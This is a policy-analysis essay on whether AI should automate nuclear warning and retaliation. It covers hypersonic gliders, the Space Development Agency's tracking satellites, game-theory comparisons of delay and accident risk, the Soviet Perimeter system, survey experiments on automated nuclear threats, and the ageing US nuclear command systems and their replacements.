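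Gliders make it harder to know where an attack is heading. A president who cannot tell whether the missiles are aimed at silos, cities or Washington does not know whether they need to hurry. O'Brien played this down, arguing that leaders would know roughly how many missiles were coming and could judge the scale of the attack from that. He is probably right about a large attack, but a handful of gliders would be more troubling because they might be a limited strike on a remote base or an attempt to kill the leadership.

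Hypersonic missiles shorten warning time most in a regional war. Shorter-range gliders use smaller rockets and start at lower speeds, and in Tracy and Wright's model a glider flying below 3.5 km/s is too dim for the older satellites to detect. An air-defence crew might have only a few minutes between first radar contact and impact in which to fire its interceptors. The claim that only machines can respond fast enough is nearly true for shooting the missile down, but a decision to retaliate, especially with nuclear weapons, can wait until after the missile lands.

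The reasons for building gliders also bear on how likely a surprise attack is. Governments and analysts most often cite countering missile defences, according to Wright and Tracy's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023). O'Brien made the same argument about Russia, whose president had spoken openly of defeating American defences. This purpose is only mildly reassuring, because such a weapon could still kill American leaders.

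### Whether a machine could judge the attack

O'Brien was open to some uses of AI in warning. He cited the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962 at a naval base known for storing nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. He thought software that linked such reports in time would have been invaluable, because American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that the warheads were probably there.

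He thought that launching weapons was different because an enemy would spoil the data. Before a crisis it would feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting began it would attack the satellites and networks that carry the real information. Unlike a Go program, which can see the whole board, a launch program could not be sure that its information was accurate. If it treated lost data as a sign of attack, a conventional strike on a satellite could start a nuclear war. O'Brien also asked how a program designed to tolerate lost data would solve the problem better than the people it replaced.

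Machine learning programs have improved greatly since 2019, and some of O'Brien's doubts about their competence are now out of date. The objection about corrupted data holds up better, because even a very capable program depends on the data from its sensors. Shanahan, writing six years after O'Brien, also described growing international agreement that AI must not replace human judgment in authorizing a launch.

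O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to give an order. The United States could add mobile command posts and back-up communications, or restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One so the president could stay aloft longer. It could also send submarines to sea with a sealed letter telling the captain what to do if the government has been destroyed. Like Lowther and McGiffin's system, the letter lets a leader decide in advance, but the captain judges what has happened and can take days to do so. The letter would therefore address much of Lowther and McGiffin's worry about a sudden attack on the leadership without using a program to assess a warning.

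### The new tracking satellites

Another response to low-flying missiles is to track them from space all the way to the target. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, partly for this purpose. GAO puts the planned spending at nearly $35 billion through fiscal 2029, and the satellites last only about five years.

The older warning satellites sit about 36,000 km up, where each one watches the same large area all the time. The new ones fly at about 1,000 km, where a dim glider is easier to detect, but each has a given place in view for only about ten minutes. The satellite's infrared sensor records the glider's heat, and an onboard computer filters out the background and draws a two-dimensional track. Lasers are supposed to pass the track from satellite to satellite and down to the ground. Software there combines tracks from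 several satellites that see the glider from different angles into a three-dimensional path.

A separate pair of satellites followed a test flight in June 2024, which is some evidence that the idea can work (Albon, 2024, *Missile Defense Agency satellites track first hypersonic launch*). The Space Development Agency's own demonstration satellites did less. GAO found that an operator had to tell them when to look, that they then recorded for ten minutes, and that the data took several days to reach the ground. One contractor launched its satellites without their onboard data-processing software and did not load it until March 2025, nearly two years later.

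The next group, Tranche 1, will be the agency's first attempt to detect launches without a prompt. As of December 2026 it is behind schedule:

- In July, Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026) counted 63 relay satellites in orbit, half the planned number, with the laser links between them still unproven. Jewett (2026), in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, reported in August that checks on the newest ones were going better after a slow start.
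- The relay satellites carry data and do not look for missiles. Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026) reported in the spring that the agency had not launched any of the Tranche 1 tracking satellites but still expected early use of the network by early 2027. At the end of October an unofficial launch calendar, Outrocket's *SDA Tranche 1 Tracking Layer B*, still had one of the five tracking launches down for 2027.
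- The other new warning satellites are late too. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the first launch to medium orbit had slipped from late 2026 to spring 2027. The first replacement for the high-orbit satellites was due to launch in May 2026, and Outrocket's *USSF-57* now gives 2027.

GAO expects full capability only with Tranche 3, whose launches are due to begin in 2029. In July the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more tracking satellites for about $1.75 billion, to be ready by the end of 2028, as part of the Golden Dome missile-defence plan. More satellites will not fix the problems GAO identified. The agency overestimated how mature its technology was and began launching Tranche 1 before finishing ground testing. Raytheon also withdrew from building seven satellites meant to improve coverage of the Indo-Pacific, where regional gliders matter most, after underestimating the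 software required. Novelly (2026) also reported in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms* that Congress might merge the agency into the Space Force.

If the network works, officers will be able to follow a glider through the long stretch that radar now misses because the glider flies low, and to narrow down its target well before impact. No program would have to recommend or choose a response. The onboard filtering would be automatic, but so was the filtering of radar data in the 1960s, and GAO does not describe the new software as machine learning.

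The satellites would not replace radar as an independent check, however, because they use infrared like the old ones. A second set in a different orbit would still catch some errors. The sunlight that caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 would probably not have triggered one in a satellite watching from another angle. A second set would help less with a ground fault like the one in 1980, because the new network sends both its two-dimensional and its combined tracks through a single ground system.

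The filtering software could also become a shared weakness. GAO reports that Pentagon test organizations doubt how well low-orbit satellites can pick out dim objects against a cluttered background. It also reports that several contractors in the first two tranches get the sensor and its filtering algorithm from the same supplier. An error in that algorithm could appear on satellites from different manufacturers at once, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation. Officials will have to decide whether two sets of infrared satellites are enough to confirm a glider attack, or whether a president should wait for radar and risk losing the silo missiles.

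## Whether a rival's automation compels your own

With better satellites a president would know more about an attack but might still respond too slowly. For this reason, some analysts expect competition to force automation on everyone. They reason that if a rival hands its nuclear decisions to machines, a state that still waits for a person will be at its mercy and will have to follow. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. They acknowledge that several governments have given assurances to the contrary, but doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. Like Schwartz and Horowitz, they think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

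In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize the reasoning behind the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of thinking. In that reasoning, two states each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets three points, and if both race, each gets two. If only one races, it gets four and the other gets none. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get two points instead of three. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes catastrophes more likely for the winner too, and that each state can influence whether the other races.

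Automated retaliation has different rewards. The lone racer gets four points because it gains something it can use to dominate its rival, but a machine that fires only after an attack gives its owner no such advantage. It also adds a chance of accidental war, which would hurt both states. If each machine takes one point from each state, then each has three points when neither builds a machine, two when one does, and one when both do. A state therefore loses a point by building a machine, whether or not its rival has one.

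This assumes that neither state fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack. A state that does fear this may gain from automation if the danger is great enough.

### When a machine is worth its accidents

A state deciding whether to let a program order its retaliation must weigh two risks. The delay risk is the yearly chance that, if people stay in charge, a rival destroys the state's forces or leaders before anyone can respond. The accident risk is the yearly chance that, if the state automates, the program launches when nobody has attacked, counting only the risk it adds to the mistakes people would make anyway.

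Suppose both disasters would be equally bad, with a loss of L. Keeping people in charge then costs the state an average of delay risk × L each year, and automating costs it accident risk × L. The L cancels out, so automating can pay only if

delay risk > accident risk

Weighing the delay risk against the accident risk is generous to automation, because it assumes that the program would remove the whole delay risk. A rival might attack anyway, and the program would then only add retaliation to the disaster. If an accidental war would be twice as bad as a successful surprise attack, the delay risk would have to be more than twice the accident risk to justify automation.

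The delay risk is the chance that the rival attempts a disarming strike in a given year multiplied by the chance that human delay lets the strike succeed. Nobody knows either figure, but if they were, for example, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the delay risk would be 1 in 10,000 per year. To be less risky than the delay, the program would have to launch by mistake less than once in 10,000 years.

Warning systems produced serious false reports of attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Even if they now do so only once a decade, the program would have to reject more than 999 out of every 1,000 such reports to meet that standard. For testers to be 95% confident that it could, it would have to reject about 3,000 realistic false attacks without a mistake, since a program that fails one time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing that many tests. A good program might well pass, but the tests would have to be simulations,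 and nobody could be sure that they resembled the next real false alarm.

### How a rival can change the delay risk

The claim that automation spreads by competition runs together several things a rival might do. The table applies the same illustrative figures to each.

| What the rival does | Yearly chance of an attempted disarming strike | Chance that human delay lets it succeed | Delay risk per year |
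|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Automates its retaliation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Speeds up its first strike | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Speeds up its first strike against a state with submarines at sea | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Speeds up conventional war but spares nuclear forces | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
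| Speeds up conventional war and hits nuclear command posts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |

A rival's automated retaliation does not raise the delay risk, because it does not help the rival strike first. It might even lower the risk a little, since a rival that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to attack early out of fear. The rival's system is still dangerous because it could fire by mistake. Automating your own retaliation would not prevent that accident, because threats cannot deter a malfunction, and it would take the decision away from officers who might recognize a few stray missiles as an error and wait.

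Two machines might also react to each other faster than anyone could intervene. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Prices recovered, but the bombing of a city could not be reversed.

A rival's faster first strike does strengthen the case for automation. If a rival moves its missiles closer or gets better at finding mobile launchers, human delay is more likely to be fatal, and the rival may also be more tempted to strike. In the table, the delay risk rises fivefold, which makes a program that misfires once in 5,000 years worth adopting when it wasn't before. This is the strongest version of the competition argument, and it is sound within its limits.

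But the state could instead rely on submarines at sea, which make delay nearly harmless and add no accident risk of the kind a launch program does. With them, the delay risk in the table falls to one in a million even against the faster strike, and no one could show that a launch program was safer than that. Submarines are expensive, though, and could become easier to find. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts worry AI might locate submarines and mobile launchers, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superhuman AI would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is wrong, states with missile silos would have more reason to launch quickly, and the case for automation would improve.

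Faster conventional war gives a state good reasons to automate its air defences and perhaps much of its conventional command. It matters for nuclear retaliation only if the fighting threatens nuclear forces or the people who command them, which can easily happen. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could strike sites linked to nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation. He writes that India attacked such sites during its 2025 war with Pakistan. A rival could reduce this pressure by not attacking these sites, and this restraint would harm it much less than losing a nuclear war.

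### Perimeter and the American response

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating retaliation, and its reasons fit the comparison well. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed Soviet officers and weapon designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a Pentagon study. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told them that his service was "very much afraid" of an American first strike. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missiles and their control systems for more than 30 years, said that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively. In effect, both men thought the delay risk was high. The American Pershing II missiles in Europe added to the fear. Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee official, said these missiles could reach the leadership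 in Moscow but not most of the Soviet missiles.

How much the Soviet Union automated is less clear, because the witnesses contradict each other. In December 1992 Korobushin described a system, already in place, that would detect nuclear explosions by their light, radioactivity and pressure, then automatically send up command rockets to broadcast launch codes to every surviving missile. Nine months later Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. By Surikov's account, the trigger was never built.

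A month later, Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, gave an account based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. American officials confirmed some of its details. The General Staff would first send a message that unlocked a radio station near Moscow. If the station lost contact with the General Staff and its sensors registered nuclear explosions, it would form a launch order, and a small team would carry out a few mechanical steps. The rest was automatic. Blair's account may explain the contradiction. The Soviet Union probably built the sensors and command rockets but kept a few people at the last step, so even very frightened leaders seem to have stopped short of making a launch fully automatic.

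They also left the system off in normal times, as Korobushin said when an interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off. A state that switches its machine on only in a crisis greatly reduces the risk of an accident but keeps most of the protection, because a surprise attack is most likely in a crisis. This is the best design idea in favour of automated retaliation, and the simple comparison leaves it out unless it counts only the days when the machine is on.

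Dead Hand's weakness is that a crisis also makes false signals more likely. RAND, an American research institute, analysed three routes to accidental nuclear war, including a false signal of attack in Dead Hand. It used fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that would produce it. Suppose leaders switch the system on in one year out of 50. Suppose that while it is on, the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely registering a nuclear explosion, the link to the leadership has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the crew goes ahead half the time. If these failures are unrelated, the chance of an accidental launch is 1 in 10 million per year.

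But if the crisis is a conventional war, heavy bombing near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut the link at the same time. If the chance of a false reading rises to 1 in 20 and the chance of a broken link to 1 in 2, the yearly chance of an accidental launch is 1 in 4,000, which is higher than the 1-in-5,000 delay risk in the table for such a war. These figures are invented, but the failures are not independent. Blair thought the risk of an accident was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis.

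The United States did not build a matching machine. According to Blair, it had its own answer to the same fear, "with less technical gadgetry". From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The United States also had flying command posts that could send launch orders. Korobushin described the Soviet command rockets as a "similar but better" version of these, developed in 1977. So the two countries did compete, with the Soviet Union copying the American ability to get an order through after an attack but using a different method.

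This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret and Americans could hardly feel compelled to match a system they did not know about. American intelligence tracked a test of it on 13 November 1984, when a command rocket relayed a launch order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, but Blair writes that the test seemed unremarkable at the time. The years since 1993, when Blair described Perimeter in the *New York Times*, provide better evidence. American governments have known about it for more than three decades, and in 2019 Lowther and McGiffin publicly urged them to consider something similar, yet the United States has kept the launch decision with people. But it also has submarines at sea, so we can infer little from its restraint about what a state without them would do.

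### Threats that leave something to chance

A government could use automation to threaten a rival as well as to defend itself, and competition works differently when it does. A rival that can retaliate may not believe a nuclear threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Political scientists disagree about how serious this problem is. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whose research Schwartz and Horowitz discuss, found little evidence that nuclear threats achieve much beyond self-defence. In 1999, for example, Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back.

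The economist Thomas Schelling proposed a way round the problem. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountain climbers tied together. One wants something from the other and threatens to jump, which is hard to believe because both would die. But if he moves closer to the edge, where he might slip, the danger is real even though he doesn't want to fall. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Similarly, a leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, and wait for the other side to back down.

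Even a small risk of war can be reason enough to give in. A government that weighs its options calmly should give in when the chance of war times the harm of war exceeds the harm of giving in. If nuclear war would be a hundred times worse than losing the dispute, the government should give in whenever the chance of war is above 1%.

Automation would take this further, because a leader who hands the launch to a program can say that the decision is no longer his. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's observation that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". They compare automating the launch to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who does this has a good chance of winning if the other driver sees it.

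In this game, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a state does worse by matching a rival that has already committed itself to automatic war than by backing down. Suppose that two states in a crisis get three points each if both leave room to compromise. If one commits itself and the other backs down, the first gets four points and the second gets two. If both commit themselves, they get nothing. Each state is therefore under pressure to commit first. In a crisis, that pressure might be more dangerous than an ordinary arms race, because both sides could rush to switch on their machines.

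The analogy is limited because outsiders can see a steering wheel on the road but not a program's settings. Leaders can publicly switch a machine on and secretly keep a way to turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that people would have to design the system, activate it and perhaps refrain from overriding it. They argue that even a doubtful claim could work, because a rival would have to consider that it might be true.

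### Three survey experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on the British public and on members of parliament. All participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin would make the decision himself, and in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they had also confirmed that the system was on.

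The respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should cross it anyway. They also judged how likely Russia was to use one by mistake.

| Respondents | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make them more willing to back down? | Did it make an accident seem more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
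| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | Possibly, but the difference could be chance | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No, about 39% either way | Yes, by about 9 points | No |

In the first survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the line, against 11% of those who read about the ordinary one. The automated group read the blunt statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this phrase from the second survey to make the test harder, and the effect on willingness to back down became too uncertain to count as a finding. The MPs also read the milder wording, and because there were so few of them, each answered questions about both threats, in random order.

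In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz told general readers that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down." The first survey supports both claims, but the second supports only the claim about credibility, and the MPs' answers support only the claim about backing down. In their research paper, they more cautiously call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and say that the MPs' answers on credibility suggest the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

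The MPs' answers are the hardest to explain. They did not think an automated system more likely to fire, or to fire by accident, yet fewer of them would risk standing firm against one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a machine, and preferred the certain harm of backing down to an unknown risk of annihilation. Or the MPs may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. Both explanations are plausible, and the surveys can't distinguish between them. The difference of nine points among 117 people is only about ten MPs, so it is weak evidence.

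The scenario also gave automation an advantage, because intelligence agencies confirmed that the machine was on. In a real crisis they might be unable to tell. On the other hand, NATO members had promised to defend Estonia, which made backing down harder. In the first survey, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing Putin's line in each version of the scenario, so automation was far from decisive.

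A leader could also get some of the benefit of an automated nuclear threat without automation. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz compared automated and ordinary explicit threats with a vague one that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats were more believable and more effective than the vague one. Being explicit also had a drawback. The automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than the vague threat did, but its effects on both did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary explicit threat.

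Automation might strengthen deterrence in the same way. An enemy who knows that retaliation is guaranteed may decide not to attack, which was Lowther and McGiffin's reason for wanting a machine. This could work for a state without a secure second strike. A leader who trusts the system also has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since retaliation will follow even if he is killed, and that would be a real gain in safety. But a machine can deter only an enemy who knows about it, so a secret one such as Perimeter can only reassure its owner. Schwartz and Horowitz also report that nearly all scholars, even those relatively optimistic about automation, see substantial risk in removing people from the decision. And the same machine could carry out either a threat to use nuclear weapons over Estonia or a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, so a rival who learns of it cannot be sure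 which purpose it serves.

### Russia, China, North Korea, India and Pakistan

Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to add AI to both conventional and nuclear command. He does not name specific nuclear systems, and Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority for the United States. Outsiders know much less about other states. Most claims about them rest on official statements, what a state's weapons would allow it to do, or guesses about what its leaders fear.

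Russian leaders have said openly that they are improving nuclear command. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that in November 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading its control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today". The blog post *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* carries a translated Interfax report that Russia has modernized Perimeter. Whether the modernized system uses machine learning or still needs a crew is a matter of inference. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

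In the same Interfax report, Viktor Yesin, chief of staff of Russia's missile forces in the mid-1990s, discussed how Russia should respond to a faster American strike. He said that if the United States put missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to give up its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first. Yesin had retired and did not speak for the government. But his answer illustrates how fear of a disarming strike can push a state toward pre-emption, which needs no new technology, as well as toward automation.

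China has about 600 warheads, and Schwartz and Horowitz cite a projection of around 1,500 by 2035. For decades it relied on a small force that would retaliate after an attack. American defence officials now believe that it is moving toward launching on warning, though China has not announced such a policy. If they are right, China's leaders are coming under the kind of deadline for deciding whether to launch that American presidents have had since the Cold War, while the growing arsenal makes China harder to disarm. Faster warning software would be useful to such a force, but that is only a reason to suspect that China wants it. In November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

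**North Korea.** A 2022 law provides for an immediate and automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of North Korea's nuclear forces. On paper, this is the closest any government has come to announcing a dead hand. But "automatic" could refer to standing orders to officers as easily as to a machine, so the wording doesn't establish that a launch program exists. The likely motive is fear that a surprise attack would begin by killing the country's one leader. Because North Korea's arsenal is also small, its delay risk is probably the highest of any nuclear state. Unlike the Soviet Union, it made the arrangement public, which is consistent with Schelling's logic.

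Between India and Pakistan, distance sets the time pressure. If one ignores air resistance and the Earth's curve, a missile on the most efficient path to a target R metres away flies for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. New Delhi and Islamabad are about 700 km apart, so the flight would take 378 seconds, a little over six minutes. The rocket's burn might add another minute.

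Neither country could fit the American sequence of assessment, briefing and decision into the time available, and a program could do so only by replacing the leader's decision. A missile that arrives in seven minutes makes the delay risk high, which might make automation attractive, but it also makes the accident risk high because it leaves almost no time to check a false report. Hiding or dispersing missiles, or arranging in advance who may give the order if the leaders die, would protect the ability to retaliate without requiring a decision in those seven minutes. However, an officer given the power to launch might use it without good reason.

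## Old technology in US nuclear forces and its replacement

The United States has kept the launch decision with people, and its old equipment has made that easier. Much of the equipment that carries a launch order dates from the 1960s and 1970s. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernizing nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service. The old equipment's separation from other systems will disappear when it is replaced if that separation came only from its age, but engineers can build it again if it came from the way they laid out the connections.

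### Floppy disks and buried cables

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) is one of several overlapping systems that carry launch orders from command centres to forces in the field. GAO's *Information Technology* (2016) listed SACCS as 53 years old and reported that it ran on an IBM Series/1 computer with 8-inch floppy disks. IBM introduced that computer in 1976 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016), so the Air Force had already replaced the system's computer at least once.

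GAO calculated that a modern flash drive could store as much data as 3.2 million of the floppy disks, according to The Hill's *US nuclear emergency messaging system still uses floppy disks*. If that drive held 256 gigabytes, each disk held about 80 kilobytes, or some 40 pages of typed text. The Air Force switched to solid-state storage in June 2019, according to Insinna's *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* (2019).

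Missile crews also depend on the Hardened Intersite Cable System, a network of buried cables that connects the silos of the Minuteman III, the current land-based missile, to the underground launch centres that control them. At F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which has 150 missiles, five launch centres monitor each squadron of 50.

Nobody had to decide to keep these systems off the internet, because engineers designed them before it existed. They hardened the cables so that orders could get through even during an attack. When the rest of the military moved to shared networks, the Pentagon left the nuclear systems largely as they were. A spokeswoman said in 2016 that SACCS remained in use because "it still works."

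### Security through obsolescence

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, who commanded the squadron that maintains SACCS, told Insinna that "it's the age that provides that security." He added, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is the number that internet-style networks use to deliver data to a machine.

Without an IP address, SACCS offers a hacker abroad no direct route in, but this protection doesn't depend on the system's age. A computer built this year is just as hard to reach if nobody connects it to anything, and a 1970s computer becomes reachable once someone connects it to a modern network through an adapter. The 2019 upgrade gave SACCS storage that was decades newer, yet Rossi said four months later that the system had no IP address.

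The Series/1 has little room for code because it is old, and this limit is the best argument for old machines. A program that fits on a few 80-kilobyte disks has few places for a mistake or a hidden instruction, and a specialist can read all of it. The limit also keeps AI out, because a large language model takes up billions of bytes and would not fit on a Series/1. A modern computer on a sealed network would be equally safe from remote hackers, but it would have plenty of room for a learning program.

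The unusual disk formats add the least security. Few people own an 8-inch disk drive, which would stop a casual hacker, but a government that wanted to attack American nuclear command could buy old IBM machines and hire people who remember how they work.

The rarity of the technology also makes SACCS hard to maintain. GAO found that its parts had become obsolete and hard to find. When a circuit board fails, a technician may spend hours at a microscope replacing a single copper wire. The Air Force hired civilians for this work because airmen would need years of training to match them. Some of the civilians have done it for more than a decade, and Rossi said their level of expertise "is very hard to replace."

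SACCS also runs newer software than its old hardware suggests. Air Force programmers in Nebraska constantly rewrite it, including the screens that missile crews use, so an attacker who could not reach SACCS might try to reach the programmers instead. Only careful checking would stop bad code that an authorized person loaded, because neither the old hardware nor the missing IP address would block it.

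### The loss of contact with 50 missiles

On 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren lost communication with a squadron of 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Thomas, told the American Forces Press Service that one launch centre apparently "didn't wait to take its turn."

The squadron's five launch centres shared a communication system and took turns checking each missile's status. When their queries fell out of sequence, the signals blocked one another. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the interference to 50 people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency. Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board at one centre and found no evidence of sabotage. According to DefenceTalk, the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s.

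The Pentagon played the incident down and said it had never lost command and control. John Noonan, a former missile officer at the base, called it "a very serious reliability issue". In about 300 day-long alerts, he had lost contact with a single missile three or four times. The two descriptions are compatible because the military also has aircraft that can launch the silo missiles, which could have given it another way to fire them while the ground crews could not communicate with them. But the outage was also a problem for negative control because it affected security protocols built into the missile system, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010).

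This is good evidence against relying on old parts, especially parts that have failed before, but not against isolation, since a connection to an outside network would not have kept the board from failing. Isolation probably made the fault easier to find, because only five centres could have been sending the signals. In a newer system, a simple program that recorded when each centre transmitted would have shown which one was out of turn, without any link beyond the missile field.

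The outage also shows that computers on an isolated network can still disrupt each other. A saboteur who reached the cable might be able to deliberately cause the kind of disruption that the circuit board caused.

### What the new systems connect

Most of the budget figures below come from the Congressional Research Service, which listed the Pentagon's requests for fiscal 2026.

| In use now | Replacement | Money | Schedule |
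|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III missiles, silos and launch centres | Sentinel | At least $141 billion in total, with $4.6 billion requested for fiscal 2027 | First flight in 2027 or 2028, rollout in the early 2030s |
| AEHF communication satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | $1.3 billion | In development |
| SBIRS missile-warning satellites | Next-Gen OPIR | $12.9 billion, including other warning and tracking satellites | First satellite finished in January 2026, launch now expected in 2027 |
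| E-4B flying command centre | E-4C | $1.8 billion | Contract signed in 2024 |
| E-6B aircraft, as a relay to submarines | E-130J | $1.2 billion | E-6B to keep flying until fiscal 2038 |
| E-6B aircraft, as an airborne launch centre | Not yet chosen | Not yet set | Air Force began consulting industry in December 2025 |

Sentinel is by far the largest of these. Its cost grew so much that in 2024 it triggered a legally required review, and the Pentagon withdrew the program's approval to enter full development. In February 2026, Losey's *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* reported that the Air Force expected a new approval by the end of the year. In September the new cost figures were still not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

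The flight-test date, by contrast, has moved earlier. In February, GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) gave March 2028 for the first flight, about four years later than originally planned. By September the Air Force was aiming for 2027, according to *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026).

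The delay has more to do with the silos than the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos, but they turned out to be too old or too expensive to refurbish, and it now plans to dig 450 new ones. Up to 120 could be on land it would have to buy, according to Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, and in October it began another environmental review.

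The Air Force also plans to bury new cables. The Department of Defense's notice to builders, *Sources Sought Announcement of Ground Based Strategic Deterrent Utility Corridor* (2025), describes 1,500 to 2,500 miles of new lines at F.E. Warren alone, mostly along the route of the old cable. The lines would link the silos, the launch centres and a wing command centre. The Army Corps of Engineers has since invited bids for work worth up to $1.7 billion, according to the contracting site G2Xchange. Another contracting site, Govly, lists fibre among the materials.

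Spending and digging that much for a private network is the best public evidence that the Air Force means to keep the silos isolated after the old equipment is gone. But a notice to trenching contractors would not list every connection. The wing command centre deserves the most attention, because a link from there to any other network could expose every silo on the new lines.

Sentinel will differ from Minuteman more in its software than in its cable. GAO describes it as "software-intensive", and officials expect to adapt its modular design as threats and technology change. Minuteman was hard to change without new hardware, whereas Sentinel could gain a function through a software update. Such updates would make a fault like the one in 2010 easier to fix. They would also make it easier to add an AI program years after the system enters service, without new cable or any change that outsiders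 would notice.

The communication satellites were never as isolated as a buried cable, because their signals travel by radio, which an enemy can try to intercept or jam. Their security therefore depends on encryption and resistance to jamming. The current AEHF satellites also serve conventional forces. The Space Force is developing other satellites for protected tactical communications, which might let it put nuclear messages on their own system, but a nuclear-only satellite would still need strong encryption.

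Missile-warning software cannot be sealed off either, because it has to take in outside data. Besides the satellite and radar data, it receives reports from sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and some of the radars also serve missile defence. Engineers can limit which sensors feed the software and what form the data takes, but they cannot cut off outside data entirely. Engineering problems and complex software have already raised the cost of the sensor for the new Next-Gen OPIR satellites by about $340 million, according to Inkstick, and the first satellite was finished four months late. Defense Daily reported in 2020 that the ground system might not be ready when that satellite was.

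The E-4C and the E-130J replace aircraft from the 1970s and 1980s. A flying command centre needs plenty of incoming data to be useful. For the silos, the more important question is what will replace the E-6B as an airborne launch centre, because the E-130J will only relay messages to submarines. In the defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress withheld some Air Force money until it received a plan for an airborne command post. Such an aircraft protects against a failure of the ground centres or their cable, but a silo must then accept commands by a second route, which designers must also secure.

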